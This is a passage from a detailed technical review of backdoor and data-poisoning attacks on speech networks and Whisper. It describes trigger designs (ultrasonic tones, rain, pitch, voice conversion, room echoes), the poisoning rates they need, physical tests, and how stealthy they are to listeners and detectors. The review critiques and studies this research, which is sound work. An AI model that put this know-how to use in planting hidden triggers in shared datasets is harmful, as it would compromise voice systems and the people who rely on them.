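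All three networks received MFCCs computed from 40 mel bands, using the usual 25-millisecond windows, taken every 10 milliseconds. Two were convolutional networks, with 284,778 and 5,975,882 weights. The larger design came from Liu, Ma and colleagues. The third network, with 180,569 weights, was an LSTM, a type of recurrent network designed to retain information over many frames, with an attention layer that sets how much each frame counts. Koffas and colleagues trained every network 15 times for each setting because random starting weights affect the result.

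They measured attack success on the entire test set, including clips of the target word, which flatters the weakest triggers.

### Length, position and splitting

The shortest tone, 20 milliseconds long, worked almost every time in both convolutional networks when it was placed in the middle of the clip and at least 200 training clips were poisoned (1.5% of the ten-word training set or 0.5% of the 30-word one). Koffas and colleagues then poisoned only 20 to 80 clips for these two networks, to see differences between triggers.

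The attack's success rate rose roughly in line with the tone's length. Tones of a quarter of a second or more had a high success rate with only 20 poisoned clips, or 0.05% of the 30-word training set. Tones of 20 to 80 milliseconds did poorly with 20 clips and much better with 80 clips. Because nobody can hear the tone, an attacker has little reason to keep it short and can make it last the whole one-second clip.

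The position of a long tone made no difference to how well the attack worked on the convolutional networks. On the small convolutional network, a short tone worked worst in the middle of the clip, and Koffas and colleagues suggest that this is because it overlaps with the spoken word there. On the LSTM, a short tone worked best at the end.

Koffas and colleagues also split the tone into five equal pieces spread over the clip. This made short tones considerably more effective in the small convolutional network and the LSTM, but helped in the large convolutional network only at 20 milliseconds. A likely reason is that splitting puts some of the tone in more frames. An unbroken 20-millisecond tone overlaps four or five of the 98 frames in a one-second clip, while five 4-millisecond pieces overlap 14 or 15. Splitting an 80-millisecond tone only doubles the number, from about 10 to about 20. With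 short split tones in less than 0.5% of the training data, they reached success rates above 99%.

### Clean accuracy

The table compares networks trained on clean data with those trained on the largest number of poisoned clips. Each figure for the poisoned networks is an average over all tone lengths and positions.

| Network | Words | Poisoned clips | Clean accuracy without poisoning | Clean accuracy with poisoning |
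|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional | 10 | 80 | 90.13% | 90.14% |
| Small convolutional | 30 | 80 | 87.58% | 87.47% |
| Large convolutional | 10 | 80 | 95.71% | 95.85% |
| Large convolutional | 30 | 80 | 95.14% | 93.52% |
| LSTM with attention | 10 | 160 | 91.27% | 90.72% |
| LSTM with attention | 30 | 160 | 91.45% | 91.77% |

Most of the changes are too small for a developer to notice, and three of the six are slight improvements. Koffas and colleagues call the differences for the convolutional networks negligible, but that understates the change in the large one with 30 words. Its accuracy fell steadily as the number of poisoned clips rose, ending 1.6 points lower. Its results also had a spread of 3.6 points, compared with 0.5 for the clean network, so some of the poisoned networks must have done noticeably worse.

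### The recurrent network

The LSTM was harder to attack with short tones, even with up to 160 poisoned clips. Koffas and colleagues found that after training with 200 poisoned clips and a 20-millisecond tone, its attention layer gave no special weight to the frames of a poisoned clip that contained the tone. They concluded that attention makes a network more robust, and that it could be difficult to plant a backdoor in an LSTM unless the attacker chooses the trigger carefully.

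The conclusion drawn from the measured attention weights is a conjecture based on very few examples. The LSTM also differed from the other two networks in its recurrent layers and had the fewest weights, and the experiment did not separate the effects of these differences.

A later test suggests that any resistance is limited to short tones or small numbers of poisoned clips. *Towards Stealthy Backdoor Attacks against Speech Recognition via Elements of Sound* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, including Koffas, 2023) used a 100-millisecond ultrasonic tone and a poisoning rate of 1%. Against an LSTM, the attack succeeded 98.6% of the time with ten words and 98.1% with 30, the highest rate among four networks in the 30-word test. Against a transformer, which relies on attention throughout, it succeeded 97.1% of the time in both tests. Clean accuracy fell by less than one percentage point in every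 case. The networks used mel spectrograms, so the attack does not depend on MFCCs, the only input that Koffas and colleagues had tried earlier.

### Why so few examples are enough

The 80 poisoned clips contain different words by different speakers, and the only things they reliably share are the tone and the label "off". Learning to link the tone to "off" lowers the network's error on all of them at once, whereas memorising them would lower it one clip at a time. The high success rates on test clips, which the network never saw in training, show that it learned the link.

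The training formula explains why ordinary clips do not prevent this. Suppose that a unit inside the network responds to the tone with strength *h*, and that a weight *w* connects it to the output "off". Let *p* be the probability that the network gives to "off" for a particular clip. With the softmax formula and cross-entropy, that clip changes the weight by

Δ*w* = ε*h*(1 − *p*)  if its label is "off",

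Δ*w* = −ε*hp*  if its label is any other word.

In a clean clip *h* is close to zero, so the clip leaves *w* almost unchanged. In a poisoned clip *h* is large and the label is always "off", so the clip raises *w*, and hardly anything lowers it. By contrast, a unit that responds to the vowel in "off" also responds to similar vowels in "on" and "stop", so clips of those words lower its weight. The small convolutional network also processed the 80 poisoned clips more than 17,000 times in total, because it made an average of 221 passes through the ten-word training set.

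The rule can then override a word without affecting clean speech. Suppose that for a clean clip of "stop" the last layer's totals are 6 for "stop", 1 for "off" and 0 for each of the other eight words. The softmax formula gives "stop" a probability of 97%. If the tone adds 8 to the total for "off", raising it to 9, the probability of "off" becomes 95%.

The tone was also unusually easy to distinguish from everything else in the data. The original recordings contained nothing above 8,000 Hz, and converting them to 44,100 samples a second cannot create higher frequencies. About a quarter of the 40 mel bands cover 8,000 to 22,050 Hz, so they were practically empty in every clean clip. The tone falls in the top band. This follows from the experiment's set-up, but Koffas and colleagues did not test how much it helped the attack. Recordings made at 44,100 samples a second contain hiss and the upper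 part of sounds such as "s", which could make the tone somewhat less distinctive.

Mathematical work supports the idea that such empty space favours an attacker. In *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective*, Wang, Kundu and colleagues (2023) proved that, for networks with two possible answers, the best trigger changes the input in the direction in which clean data become rare fastest. Even a tiny trigger can work if it lies in a direction in which clean data never vary. In *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026) reached a similar result for simpler models and saw the same pattern in a deep image network. They also found that training with a stronger trigger reduces accuracy on clean data less, which fits what Liu, Ma and colleagues had found with longer noise.

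In principle, one poisoned example can be enough. Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025), in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks*, proved this for linear classifiers and, under further conditions, for networks with several layers. For a linear classifier, the strength *r* of the poisoned example has to satisfy

*r* > ½(*n*τ*R* + √(*n*²τ²*R*² + 4/*K*))

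*n* is the number of clean examples, *R* is the largest size any of them can have, τ limits how closely any of them points in the trigger's direction, and *K* sets how heavily training errors count. The required strength *r* normally grows with the amount of clean data. But if the clean data have no component in the trigger's direction, τ is zero and the condition becomes *r* > 1/√*K*, regardless of the number of clean examples. The proof does not consider whether a developer would notice the poisoned example. A sound file also limits how loud a clip can be.

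Most direct measurements of how quickly networks learn poisoned examples come from images. In *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, Li, Koren and colleagues (2021) poisoned 10% of the training pictures and tracked the training error separately for clean and poisoned ones. The error on poisoned pictures fell much faster for all nine attacks, and for six of them it was almost zero after two passes through the data. *BackdoorBench* (2024) confirmed this in most cases but found exceptions for BadNets, a simple attack that adds a small patch to pictures. The network sometimes learned these poisoned pictures more slowly than the clean ones, yet the backdoor still worked well in the end. Fast learning is therefore common but not necessary for a backdoor to work. Koffas and colleagues did not report separate errors, so fast learning is only a plausible inference for their networks.

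Clean clips can even help the attacker. In *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues trained a small network on 500 pictures of the digits 0 to 4, each with a white patch and the false label "7", along with correctly labelled pictures of 5, 6, 8 and 9. The network then labelled only 9.8% of patched test pictures of 5, 6, 8 and 9 as "7". When they added 9,000 clean, correctly labelled pictures of 0 to 4, the rate rose to 60.5%. Before this addition, the network could use the shapes of 0 to 4 to predict the label "7", but the clean pictures left only the patch as a reliable cue. In the keyword experiment, more than 99% of the training clips provided this kind of contrast. In experiments with language models, Clarke and colleagues found that a minimum number of poisoned examples is still necessary.

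A network also needs spare capacity to learn an additional rule. When Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg examined their speech network, they found units that were inactive on clean speech but responded to the noise. Deleting the units that were least active on clean speech cut the attack success rate from 77% to 13%, which is good evidence that the backdoor depended on them. But a backdoor does not need separate units, because the researchers also built backdoors that use the same units as normal recognition.

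### The test on a phone

Koffas and colleagues then put their small convolutional network into an Android app on a Huawei P9 Lite. They had trained it with their strongest settings, which were 80 poisoned clips and a one-second tone. The app recorded one second of sound at a time and displayed any word that the network rated at least 50% probable. They played the tone from a laptop or inexpensive home cinema speakers, with the phone right beside the source or 0.5, 1 or 1.5 metres away. They repeated each test 15 times.

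When nobody spoke, the tone from the cinema speakers activated the backdoor in more than 80% of attempts at distances of up to 1 metre, and less often at 1.5 metres. The laptop's success rate was high only when the phone was right next to it. These figures are rough because each setting had only 15 attempts. For example, 13 successes out of 15 is compatible with a true rate of about 60% to 98%.

The attack failed when somebody spoke one of the other nine words at normal volume. Koffas and colleagues found that the tone was quieter than speech at every distance and concluded that the speech drowned it out. The attack was more successful when the speaker talked quietly or was further from the phone, which supports this explanation. Another possible cause is that the tone was stronger in the training clips than when it reached the phone. Flynn and colleagues found that an attack is less effective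 when the trigger is much stronger in training than in use, but nobody has checked whether this happened here.

The phone test therefore shows that ordinary equipment can play and record the tone, and that the tone can make a silent room register as "off". Only the tests with sound files showed that an attacker can use the tone to replace a spoken word. Koffas and colleagues argue that stronger equipment would make the attack more effective, but they did not test any. They also describe no control test with an untampered network, which would have shown how often the app displays "off" in silence anyway.

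### The sampling rate

The main objection to the experiment is that speech networks normally use recordings with 16,000 samples a second, which cannot contain a 21,000 Hz tone. Speech Commands uses this rate, so a volunteer could not have added the tone to it. Koffas and colleagues acknowledge that below 42,000 samples a second the attacker would have to modify the whole training set, which requires far more access than they assumed the attacker had.

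They reply that public speech recognition services accept rates above 16,000 samples a second, although 16,000 is preferred. They cite Google and Microsoft documentation consulted in April 2022, which does not show what these services accept in 2026. A service that accepts a recording at 44,100 samples a second can still convert it to 16,000 afterwards, as Whisper's software does, which removes the tone. The attack threatens only systems that keep the high frequencies all the way to the network, in both training and use.

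Even there, a filter could remove the tone, and Cai and colleagues note that it is easy to see in a spectrogram. But the way the network learned the rule does not depend on ultrasound. Any feature that is rare in clean clips and always comes with the same label is similarly easy for a network to learn, including sounds and voices within the range of ordinary speech.

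## Sounds, voices and rooms that can act as triggers

Most speech networks use recordings with 16,000 samples a second, which cannot contain the 21,000 Hz tone from the keyword experiment. Researchers have therefore looked for triggers below 8,000 Hz that people hear but take for something ordinary. An attacker can add a sound to the speech, change the speech itself, or use the echoes of a particular room.

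### Everyday sounds

Rain, a whistle and a bird call all work as triggers. Xin, Lyu and Ma tested them in *Natural Backdoor Attacks on Speech Recognition Models*, which first appeared as a book chapter in 2023, though the online version is dated 2026. They added the sounds to clips of ten words from Speech Commands and gave the altered clips a false label. An altered clip is *x* + α*v*, where *x* is the original clip, *v* is the sound and the blend ratio α sets the sound's strength.

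With a poisoning rate of 5% and a trigger sound as long as the clip, the attack succeeded at least 99.2% of the time against a convolutional network and at least 96.1% against an LSTM. Clean accuracy hardly changed in the convolutional network and fell by 0.5 to 2.2 percentage points in the LSTM. Xin, Lyu and Ma also tried a 21,000 Hz tone for comparison, which succeeded only 14.6% of the time against the convolutional network and 2.5% against the LSTM. They attribute this to the recordings' sampling rate of 16,000 samples a second.

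The attack worked even when the rain was short, quiet or rare in the training data. When the researchers varied one setting at a time, the success rate exceeded 90% with a tenth of a second of rain, and also with a poisoning rate of 2%. It exceeded 85% with α = 0.1, which makes the rain 20 decibels quieter than at full strength.

An attacker who uses an everyday sound as a trigger does not control when it occurs. Rain activates the backdoor often, but people soon notice a device that malfunctions whenever it rains. Thunder is rarer and so less likely to reveal the backdoor, but the attacker may have to wait months for it or play a recording.

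DABA, an attack from 2022, uses music and background noise in a similar way. Cai and colleagues included it in their 2023 comparison of attacks on four keyword spotters, all with a poisoning rate of 1%. DABA had a success rate of at least 99.1% in every test but lowered clean accuracy by up to 3.1 points, the largest drop in the comparison.

### Computed sounds

An attacker can compute a trigger to which networks already respond strongly, rather than choose an existing sound. In *FlowMur* (2023), the attacker does not know the victim's network, so they train a substitute on similar recordings. They then compute a universal adversarial perturbation for the substitute and use it as the trigger in poisoned clips. Training on these clips teaches the victim's network to respond to the trigger even more strongly.

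A computed trigger should also work at any moment, since the attacker cannot know when somebody will speak. The position-independent backdoor attack (PIBA), from 2022, addresses this problem. *You Are the Trigger* (2026), a paper on backdoors that respond to a particular person's voice, reports that PIBA's triggers last less than a second and imitate sounds such as birdsong and footsteps. In the comparison by Cai and colleagues, PIBA succeeded between 92.1% and 98.3% of the time.

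A computed sound can fail because its details have to survive the loudspeaker, the room and the microphone. FlowMur therefore examines whether including background noise in the computation helps. It tests the attack on recorded speech and on people speaking live, in a laboratory with about 38 decibels of background noise and a restaurant with about 50. In every setting, the success rate was at least 0.89 percentage points higher with recordings made on a MacBook than with those made on a Dell laptop, so the attack depends to some extent on the victim's microphone.

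### Pitch

A trigger can also be a property of the speech itself, but then the attacker has to supply the speech. This limits the use of these triggers against keyword spotters. Someone who can play an altered recording of "stop" that the device recognises as "left" could just as well play "left". The backdoor only hides the command from people nearby, who hear "stop". Altered speech is more useful against a system that identifies speakers, because the attacker wants to pass for somebody else.

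In *PBSM*, Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2022) raised the pitch of speech by five semitones. Raising a sound by *n* semitones multiplies its frequencies by 2^(*n*/12), so a voice at 120 Hz moves to about 160 Hz. They then added a very short, high-pitched signal next to the loudest part of each clip. People hardly notice the signal because loud sounds mask quieter ones that occur at almost the same time. Its position differs from clip to clip, so a defender cannot find it by looking for the same sound in the same place.

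The attack succeeded about 90% of the time on average against three keyword spotters, with less than 1% of the training clips poisoned. In 2023, Cai and colleagues measured how much each part of the attack contributes. On ten words, the success rate was 90.1% to 95.8% with both parts, depending on the network, and 73.1% to 85.7% with the higher pitch alone.

Small changes of pitch make poor triggers. Shifting the pitch by one semitone gave success rates of only 5% to 38%. Seven semitones gave 82% to 89%, but Cai and colleagues warn that large shifts distort the voice. Small shifts probably work poorly because people's voices naturally differ by much more than a semitone. After a small shift, a man's voice sounds like that of another man with a slightly higher voice, whose clips are correctly labelled.

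### Timbre

Timbre is the quality that distinguishes two people who say the same word at the same pitch and loudness. Voice conversion software changes it by putting a clip's words into another person's voice. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *VSVC*, trained such software on recordings of 109 speakers. They picked one speaker, converted clips of various words into that person's voice, and labelled them all with the target output.

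Poisoning less than 1% of the clips made the attack succeed about 97% of the time on average against four keyword spotters, and lowered clean accuracy by 0.45 points. An LSTM was especially easy to attack, with a success rate of 92% from 50 poisoned clips and nearly 100% from 150. Cai and colleagues explain this by noting that a new timbre affects the whole clip, whereas a short tone affects only a few frames.

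The repeated voice is also the attack's weak point. The older version of Speech Commands contains recordings by 1,881 people, and the ten-word selection has 23,682 clips, or about 13 per person. Software that groups clips by speaker could therefore reveal 150 clips in one voice. Their shared label would make them even more suspicious, because real volunteers recorded many different words.

### Rhythm and speed

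Yao, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Imperceptible Rhythm Backdoor Attacks*, changed how long the syllables last but kept the pitch and the voice. Their software finds the spoken part of a clip by its energy and edits the spectrogram of that part. To stretch the speech, it repeats some or all of the frames. To squeeze it, the software merges frames with their neighbours at regular intervals, with weights of 0.4 and 0.6:

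merged frame = 0.4*x*_i + 0.6*x*_(i+1)

Merging every second frame with the next one halves the spectrogram's length. Another network, a vocoder, turns the edited spectrogram back into a waveform, and silence fills the rest of the clip's original length.

On the older version of Speech Commands, 150 to 200 poisoned clips were enough for success rates above 99.9%, but subtle changes were hard for the model to learn. With 50 poisoned clips, speech stretched to 1.5 times its length succeeded as a trigger 86.7% of the time, compared with only 10.7% for speech stretched to 1.2 times. Even with 200 clips, the 1.2-times stretch reached only 86.8%.

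In *Speed Master*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied a similar idea to networks that identify speakers. They slowed recordings to 0.8 times their normal speed in two ways. The first plays the recording more slowly, which also lowers its pitch by almost four semitones. The second cuts the recording into overlapping pieces and joins them at new intervals, which changes the tempo but not the pitch.

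Both methods succeeded more than 98.7% of the time, but simple slowing needed a poisoning rate of only 0.6%, compared with 2% for the change of tempo. This makes sense, because simple slowing gives the network two cues instead of one. Both methods performed poorly when the poisoned clips had to keep their true labels. Speaking rate varies naturally, so an owner who speaks unusually slowly might activate the backdoor by accident, although clean accuracy fell by less than 0.7 points in these tests.

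### Emotion and audio effects

Emotion changes prosody, the melody, loudness and timing of speech. Schoof, Koffas and colleagues (2024), in *EmoBack*, used emotional prosody as the trigger against speaker identification. Yao, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *SPBA*, later applied emotional triggers to keyword spotters as well. They transcribed each clip and used a speech-generating model to produce the same word in the tone of a reference recording. Angry and happy voices needed fewer poisoned clips than sad ones to become effective triggers, and their success rate peaked at about 110 poisoned clips.

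Yao and colleagues note that most clips in the dataset are emotionally neutral. An angry voice is therefore rare in clean data, which makes it easy to learn as a trigger. Angry voices are more common in daily use, because people get angry at devices that misunderstand them, so an owner can activate such a backdoor by accident. Accuracy on neutral test clips would not measure how often this happens.

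JingleBack (Koffas and three co-authors, 2023) triggers the backdoor with effects that musicians apply to recordings. Yao and colleagues list pitch shifts, reverberation and chorus among these effects. Chorus mixes a sound with slightly delayed and detuned copies of itself. In *Pmeta-TLA*, Huang, Yao and colleagues (2026) count six techniques, which the attacker can combine into styles.

In the comparison by Cai and colleagues, attacks using one such style succeeded between 81.1% and 98.5% of the time at a poisoning rate of 1%. They chose the most effective style and note that others are less conspicuous but work less well.

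### Several triggers in one network

An attacker who wants to choose between several outputs needs a trigger for each, and triggers that are too similar can interfere with one another. Cai and colleagues planted three voices as triggers for three different words and compared two ways of choosing the voices. The attack succeeded 87.7% to 92.3% of the time with voices picked at random, and 92.8% to 97.8% of the time with voices that software had selected to be as different as possible.

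An attack with more triggers also needs more poisoned clips, so a developer is more likely to notice it. In *SPBA*, Yao and colleagues used five triggers at once: a female voice, a male voice, and angry, sad and happy speech. With ordinary training, they needed 1,000 to 1,250 poisoned clips in total to reach success rates between 96.4% and 98.4%.

They reduced this number by changing the training procedure. Normal speech and each trigger count as separate tasks with their own errors ℓ_i, and each error has a gradient ∇ℓ_i, which describes how a change in every weight would affect it. The program gives the tasks shares λ_i that add up to 1, and chooses the shares that minimise

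‖Σ_i λ_i∇ℓ_i‖²

A small step against the combined gradient does not raise the error of any task, so no trigger improves at the expense of another or of the recognition of normal speech. With this method, 400 to 500 poisoned clips gave success rates of at least 99.5%.

*Pmeta-TLA* changes the voice in only part of a clip. An encoder turns the clip into a series of vectors, one for each short stretch of sound, and a clustering program sorts the vectors into groups of similar sounds. The software replaces the vectors in one group with their closest matches from recordings of the trigger voice, and a vocoder turns the result back into sound. Placing the trigger voice at the beginning, middle or end of the clip made no measurable difference. The attack needed 350 to 450 poisoned clips for one trigger, about 50 more than full voice conversion in the same tests, and its success rate was about the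 same.

Huang and colleagues also deal with conflicts between tasks. If *g*_M is the gradient for normal speech and *g*_k the gradient for trigger *k*, the two conflict when their product *g*_k · *g*_M is negative, because a step that helps one then harms the other. In that case, the program removes the conflicting part:

*g*_k ← *g*_k − (*g*_k · *g*_M / ‖*g*_M‖²) *g*_M

One attack uses several triggers and trains the network with meta-learning, which prepares it to learn further tasks quickly. Three triggers succeeded between 98.2% and 99.7% of the time, about one percentage point more than with ordinary training. The attacker could later add a fourth trigger with only 250 to 280 poisoned clips.

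Both methods require control of the training run. An attacker who can only contribute recordings to a public collection cannot change how the developer's program combines gradients, and so would need more poisoned clips.

### The echoes of a room

In a room, a microphone picks up speech directly and also as echoes from the walls, floor and furniture. The room impulse response *h* describes these echoes. It is the recording one would get from a single very short click. Since speech is a series of samples *x*, and each sample produces the same pattern of echoes, the microphone receives

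*y*(*n*) = Σ_k *h*(*k*) *x*(*n* − *k*)

For example, an echo that travels 6.9 metres further than the direct sound arrives 20 milliseconds later. At 16,000 samples a second, that delay is *k* = 320 samples, so if the echo is 40% as strong as the direct sound, *h*(320) is 0.4. An attacker who has measured *h* once can apply this formula to any clean clip and make it sound like a recording made in that room.

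In *Devil in the Room*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024) used the impulse response as the trigger of an attack called *TrojanRoom*. When a trigger sound *v* is added to speech *x* in a digital file, the result is *x* + *v*. A device in a real room instead receives *h*₁∗*x* + *h*₂∗*v* plus noise, where ∗ stands for the sum above and *h*₁ and *h*₂ describe the paths to the microphone from the person speaking and from the loudspeaker. The network may not recognise the distorted trigger. TrojanRoom avoids this problem because the room's echoes are themselves the trigger.

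A room trigger also needs no loudspeaker, because someone can speak in the chosen room. This explains Chen and colleagues' finding that the attack gets past liveness detection, software that checks whether a voice comes from a person or a recording.

Its weakness is that *h* is specific to one position of the speaker and one of the microphone. *h* changes when either moves and, to a lesser extent, when somebody opens a door or rearranges the furniture. The network therefore has to learn a fairly general pattern, but if the pattern is too general, other rooms of similar size and shape will also activate the backdoor.

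### Ultrasound that becomes audible in the microphone

Ultrasound can get around the sampling limit if it turns into ordinary sound before the recorder filters out high frequencies. *The Silent Manipulator* (Zheng, Li and co-authors, 2023), which Ye and colleagues mention, describes an attack of this kind that uses computed ultrasonic triggers to exploit the distortion in microphones. Like inaudible voice commands, the attack relies on the small part of the microphone's output that is proportional to the square of the incoming signal.

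Two ultrasonic tones illustrate the effect. If a loudspeaker plays *s*(*t*) = cos(2π*f*₁*t*) + cos(2π*f*₂*t*), the square *s*² contains the term

cos(2π(*f*₂ − *f*₁)*t*)

Tones of 25,000 and 26,000 Hz produce a difference tone of 1,000 Hz, which passes the filter and is low enough to be recorded at 16,000 samples a second. The equipment removes the other terms, which are a constant and tones of 50,000 Hz or more. The network therefore receives an ordinary tone that nobody in the room hears.

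This answers the main objection to the 21,000 Hz tone, but a person who listens to the training data may hear the trigger. The poisoned clips have to contain it as the network will later receive it, at 1,000 Hz in this example. The attacker also needs a loudspeaker that can produce ultrasound and a victim whose microphone distorts it strongly enough. The DolphinAttack tests showed that microphones differ widely in how strongly they distort ultrasound.

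*Inaudible Backdoor Attack via Stealthy Frequency Trigger Injection in Audio Spectrogram* (2024) uses triggers at frequencies that ordinary phones and laptops can play, so the attack needs no special loudspeaker. On wake words and speaker recognition, the triggers succeeded more than 98.2% of the time in digital files and more than 81.0% of the time in physical tests. The evidence that people cannot hear them is a signal-to-noise ratio below −3.54 decibels, which means the trigger has less than half the power of the background noise. A listening test would be stronger evidence, since people can often hear a tone that has less power than the noise around it.

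### Tests through the air

A test with audio files shows only that the network has learned the trigger. *Backdooring Acoustic Foundation Models for Physically Realizable Triggers* (2026) sets stricter conditions. The attacker can only make a sound near the microphone, and cannot edit the recording or know in advance what the victim will say. Ordinary equipment must be able to play and record the trigger, and the trigger must not simply drown out the speech.

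The table lists tests in which researchers played clips that already contained the trigger through a loudspeaker and recorded them again.

| Trigger | Task | Equipment and place | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday sound | Keywords | Loudspeaker and three phones in a meeting room | 100% |
| Room echoes (TrojanRoom) | Keywords | The same | 93.3% |
| Timbre (VSVC) | Keywords | Computer speakers, phone at 0.5 metres | 80% |
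| Pitch with a short signal (PBSM) | Keywords | The same | 53% |
| Tempo (Speed Master) | Speakers | Loudspeaker and voice recorder in a conference room | 90% |

The figures for everyday sounds and room echoes come from *STEP*, in which Wang and colleagues tested a detector on physical recordings. They used only ten clips for each attack and task, recorded on all three phones, so 93.3% means 28 of 30 recordings. On speaker recognition, both triggers succeeded every time. The TrojanRoom clips already contained the chosen room's echoes before they were played through the loudspeaker. The test therefore shows that these echoes still work as a trigger when played in another room, but not that a person speaking in the chosen room activates the backdoor.

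Cai and colleagues tested timbre and pitch at the volume of a normal conversation. They attribute the low result for pitch to the phone, which may have recorded the high-pitched signal badly. But when they removed the signal from the files, the higher pitch alone still activated one of the backdoored networks 65% of the time. Unless the other networks reacted very differently, the loudspeaker and the room must have weakened the pitch trigger too.

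The tempo result comes from 100 clips, the largest stated sample in the table, and is compatible with a true rate between about 83% and 95%. Ye and colleagues had added simulated echoes and noise to the training clips to prepare the network for this test. An attacker who controls only a few recordings can add these effects to the poisoned clips, but not to the rest of the training data.

Xin, Lyu and Ma came closest to natural conditions by recording people speaking with real cicadas in the background. The attack still had a high success rate when they used these recordings as poisoned clips.

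The rhythm attack by Yao and colleagues, the five combined triggers of *SPBA* and the partial voice change of *Pmeta-TLA* have been shown to work only in digital files. Cai and colleagues also tested JingleBack only in files. Tests that played changed speech over the air used altered recordings. No test in the table had a person produce the trigger live, for example by speaking more slowly.

### What "stealthy" means

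Nearly all of these papers describe their triggers as stealthy, but the word can mean that people near the device don't notice the trigger, that a developer doesn't notice the poisoned clips in the training data, or that detection software misses them. A trigger can be stealthy in one sense but not in another. People can't hear the 21,000 Hz tone, for instance, but it is easy to see in a spectrogram.

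Four listening tests provide most of the evidence about people.

| Attack | Listeners | Clips per listener | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| PBSM (2022) | 20 | 20 altered | 19 listeners found the clips natural and intelligible |
| VSVC (2022) | 20 | 10 altered, 10 clean | Nobody could tell the two kinds apart |
| Six attacks (2023) | 10 | 5 for each attack | Natural: 100% for the 21,000 Hz tone and VSVC, 98% for PBSM, 0% for PIBA, DABA and JingleBack |
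| SPBA (2025) | 10 | 30 altered, with the originals | Average quality 3.98 out of 5, compared with 4.12 for clean clips |

The listening tests are small, so even if none of 20 listeners notices anything, up to about 14% of people might. The listeners in the VSVC test were students who had passed a Chinese exam in English as a foreign language, and native speakers might be better at noticing odd pronunciation. The PBSM test of 2022 included no clean clips for comparison.

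In listening tests, the question put to listeners matters as much as the scores. The 2023 test asked whether a clip sounded natural, and no clip with a PIBA trigger passed. But PIBA's triggers are meant to resemble birdsong and footsteps, which people may well ignore in a real room. A one-second recording of "stop" with a bird in it can sound edited without anyone suspecting an attack. Conversely, a converted voice sounds natural because it is a human voice, but someone who knows the original speaker would notice the change at once.

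Other papers use software instead of listeners to judge recordings. Ye and colleagues had two programs rate the quality of 1,000 recordings. The first gave more than 3 points to 925 clean recordings, 886 with a changed tempo and 845 with a changed speed. For the second, the figures were 974, 913 and 751 respectively. Simply slowing a recording noticeably lowers its quality, at least by the second program's ratings. These programs estimate how good a recording sounds, not whether it seems suspicious. *Pmeta-TLA* describes its clips as natural to human ears but reports no listening test.

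A false label can give away even a recording that sounds perfectly natural, and none of the listening tests dealt with this. Clean-label attacks keep the correct labels but need far more poisoned clips. With rain as the trigger, Xin, Lyu and Ma needed about 1,000 poisoned clips for a success rate above 90% against the convolutional network. That was 5% of the training set, or about half of all clips of the target word. Cai and colleagues poisoned 9% of the clips and reached average success rates of 81% with pitch and 73% with timbre. If the 9% refers to the whole training set, as their other poisoning rates do, they altered about nine-tenths of the clips of the target word.

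Claims about whether software can detect a trigger depend on which software the researchers tested and what data they gave it. Yao and colleagues call their rhythm trigger undetectable mainly because a speaker verification program still recognised the same person in the altered clips, and a speech recogniser still transcribed the same words. Voice conversion failed the speaker verification test almost completely. But that test compared every altered clip with its original, which a developer who receives a poisoned dataset does not have. The developer would have to look for patterns across the whole dataset, such as one voice or speaking rate that always comes with the same label.

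## Backdoors in systems that transcribe or interpret whole sentences

A keyword spotter gives one answer per clip, so a backdoor has to change only one decision. A speech recogniser makes a separate decision for every word or word fragment, and the attacker needs all of them to come out right. In a recogniser with a decoder, such as Whisper, the probability of writing the pieces *y*_1 to *y*_n for the audio *x* is

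P(*y*_1 | *x*) × P(*y*_2 | *y*_1, *x*) × … × P(*y*_n | *y*_1, …, *y*_(n−1), *x*)

If each of five pieces has a probability of 90%, the probability of the complete phrase is only 59%. The later pieces are usually easier to get because each one depends on the text so far, and the start of a phrase from the poisoned training data makes the next word more likely. The first piece is harder because the decoder has to output it instead of the words that the person actually said. A recogniser that uses connectionist temporal classification does not use the text so far, because it computes the probabilities for every frame from the audio alone. To replace a whole sentence, the trigger has to change the output wherever the recording contains speech.

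A single short sound is poorly suited to replacing a whole transcript. In *Where Do Backdoors Live?*, Fortier, Thebaud and colleagues (2025) used a 220-millisecond typewriter click as a trigger. One click at a random moment was enough to make their system misjudge a speaker's emotion, age or gender, but it failed to replace a transcript until they repeated it every 0.75 to 1.5 seconds throughout the recording. They think this is because a click affects the output for nearby frames and has little effect on distant ones. A single click takes up about 2% of a ten-second recording. In the emotion test, however, repeating the click lowered the success rate by about 10%, perhaps because the system then treated the clicks as background noise.

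In VenoMave, a targeted poisoning attack, the attacker handles the sequence by choosing a new speech state for every frame of one known recording. A backdoor attacker cannot do this, because the trigger has to work with sentences that nobody has spoken yet. But the attacker can add words to the transcript without changing the rest, or use a trigger that lasts as long as the speech.

### Early attacks on recognisers

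*TrojanModel* (2023) uses background music as a trigger, which can last for a whole sentence. Zong, Chow and colleagues chose music because earlier triggers sounded like noise and would easily have made users suspicious. They inserted the backdoor into the acoustic model, the part of a recogniser that links audio to speech sounds, without retraining the target model. The attack also worked when they played the audio through a loudspeaker and recorded it with a microphone. However, it requires a lot of access, and Wang and colleagues class it as a white-box attack because the attacker adjusts the acoustic model and the trigger together.

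CuckooAttack, published in 2025, requires the attacker only to poison the training data. According to Wang and colleagues, it adapts the trigger using an additional dataset organised by phonemes, the individual sounds of speech, and targets recognisers in real use.

### Industrial sounds that add a command

In *Hidden in Plain Sound*, Bartolini, Stoyanov and Giaretta (2024) attacked the fine-tuning of Whisper. In their scenario, a laboratory wants a robotic vehicle to obey spoken instructions. Whisper does not recognise the names of the laboratory's robots and work areas, so the laboratory downloads a dataset of suitable recordings and fine-tunes the model on it. The attacker has published this dataset and made it useful enough to attract users.

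For the dataset, seven people each read 100 instructions, ranging from "stop" to two-sentence requests. Bartolini and colleagues used 560 of these 700 recordings for training. They added two noisy copies of each, one with the sounds of an industrial site and one with those of an engineering laboratory, and a few clips of background noise with an empty transcript. They then fine-tuned Whisper Tiny, the smallest version of Whisper, on the resulting 1,700 clips.

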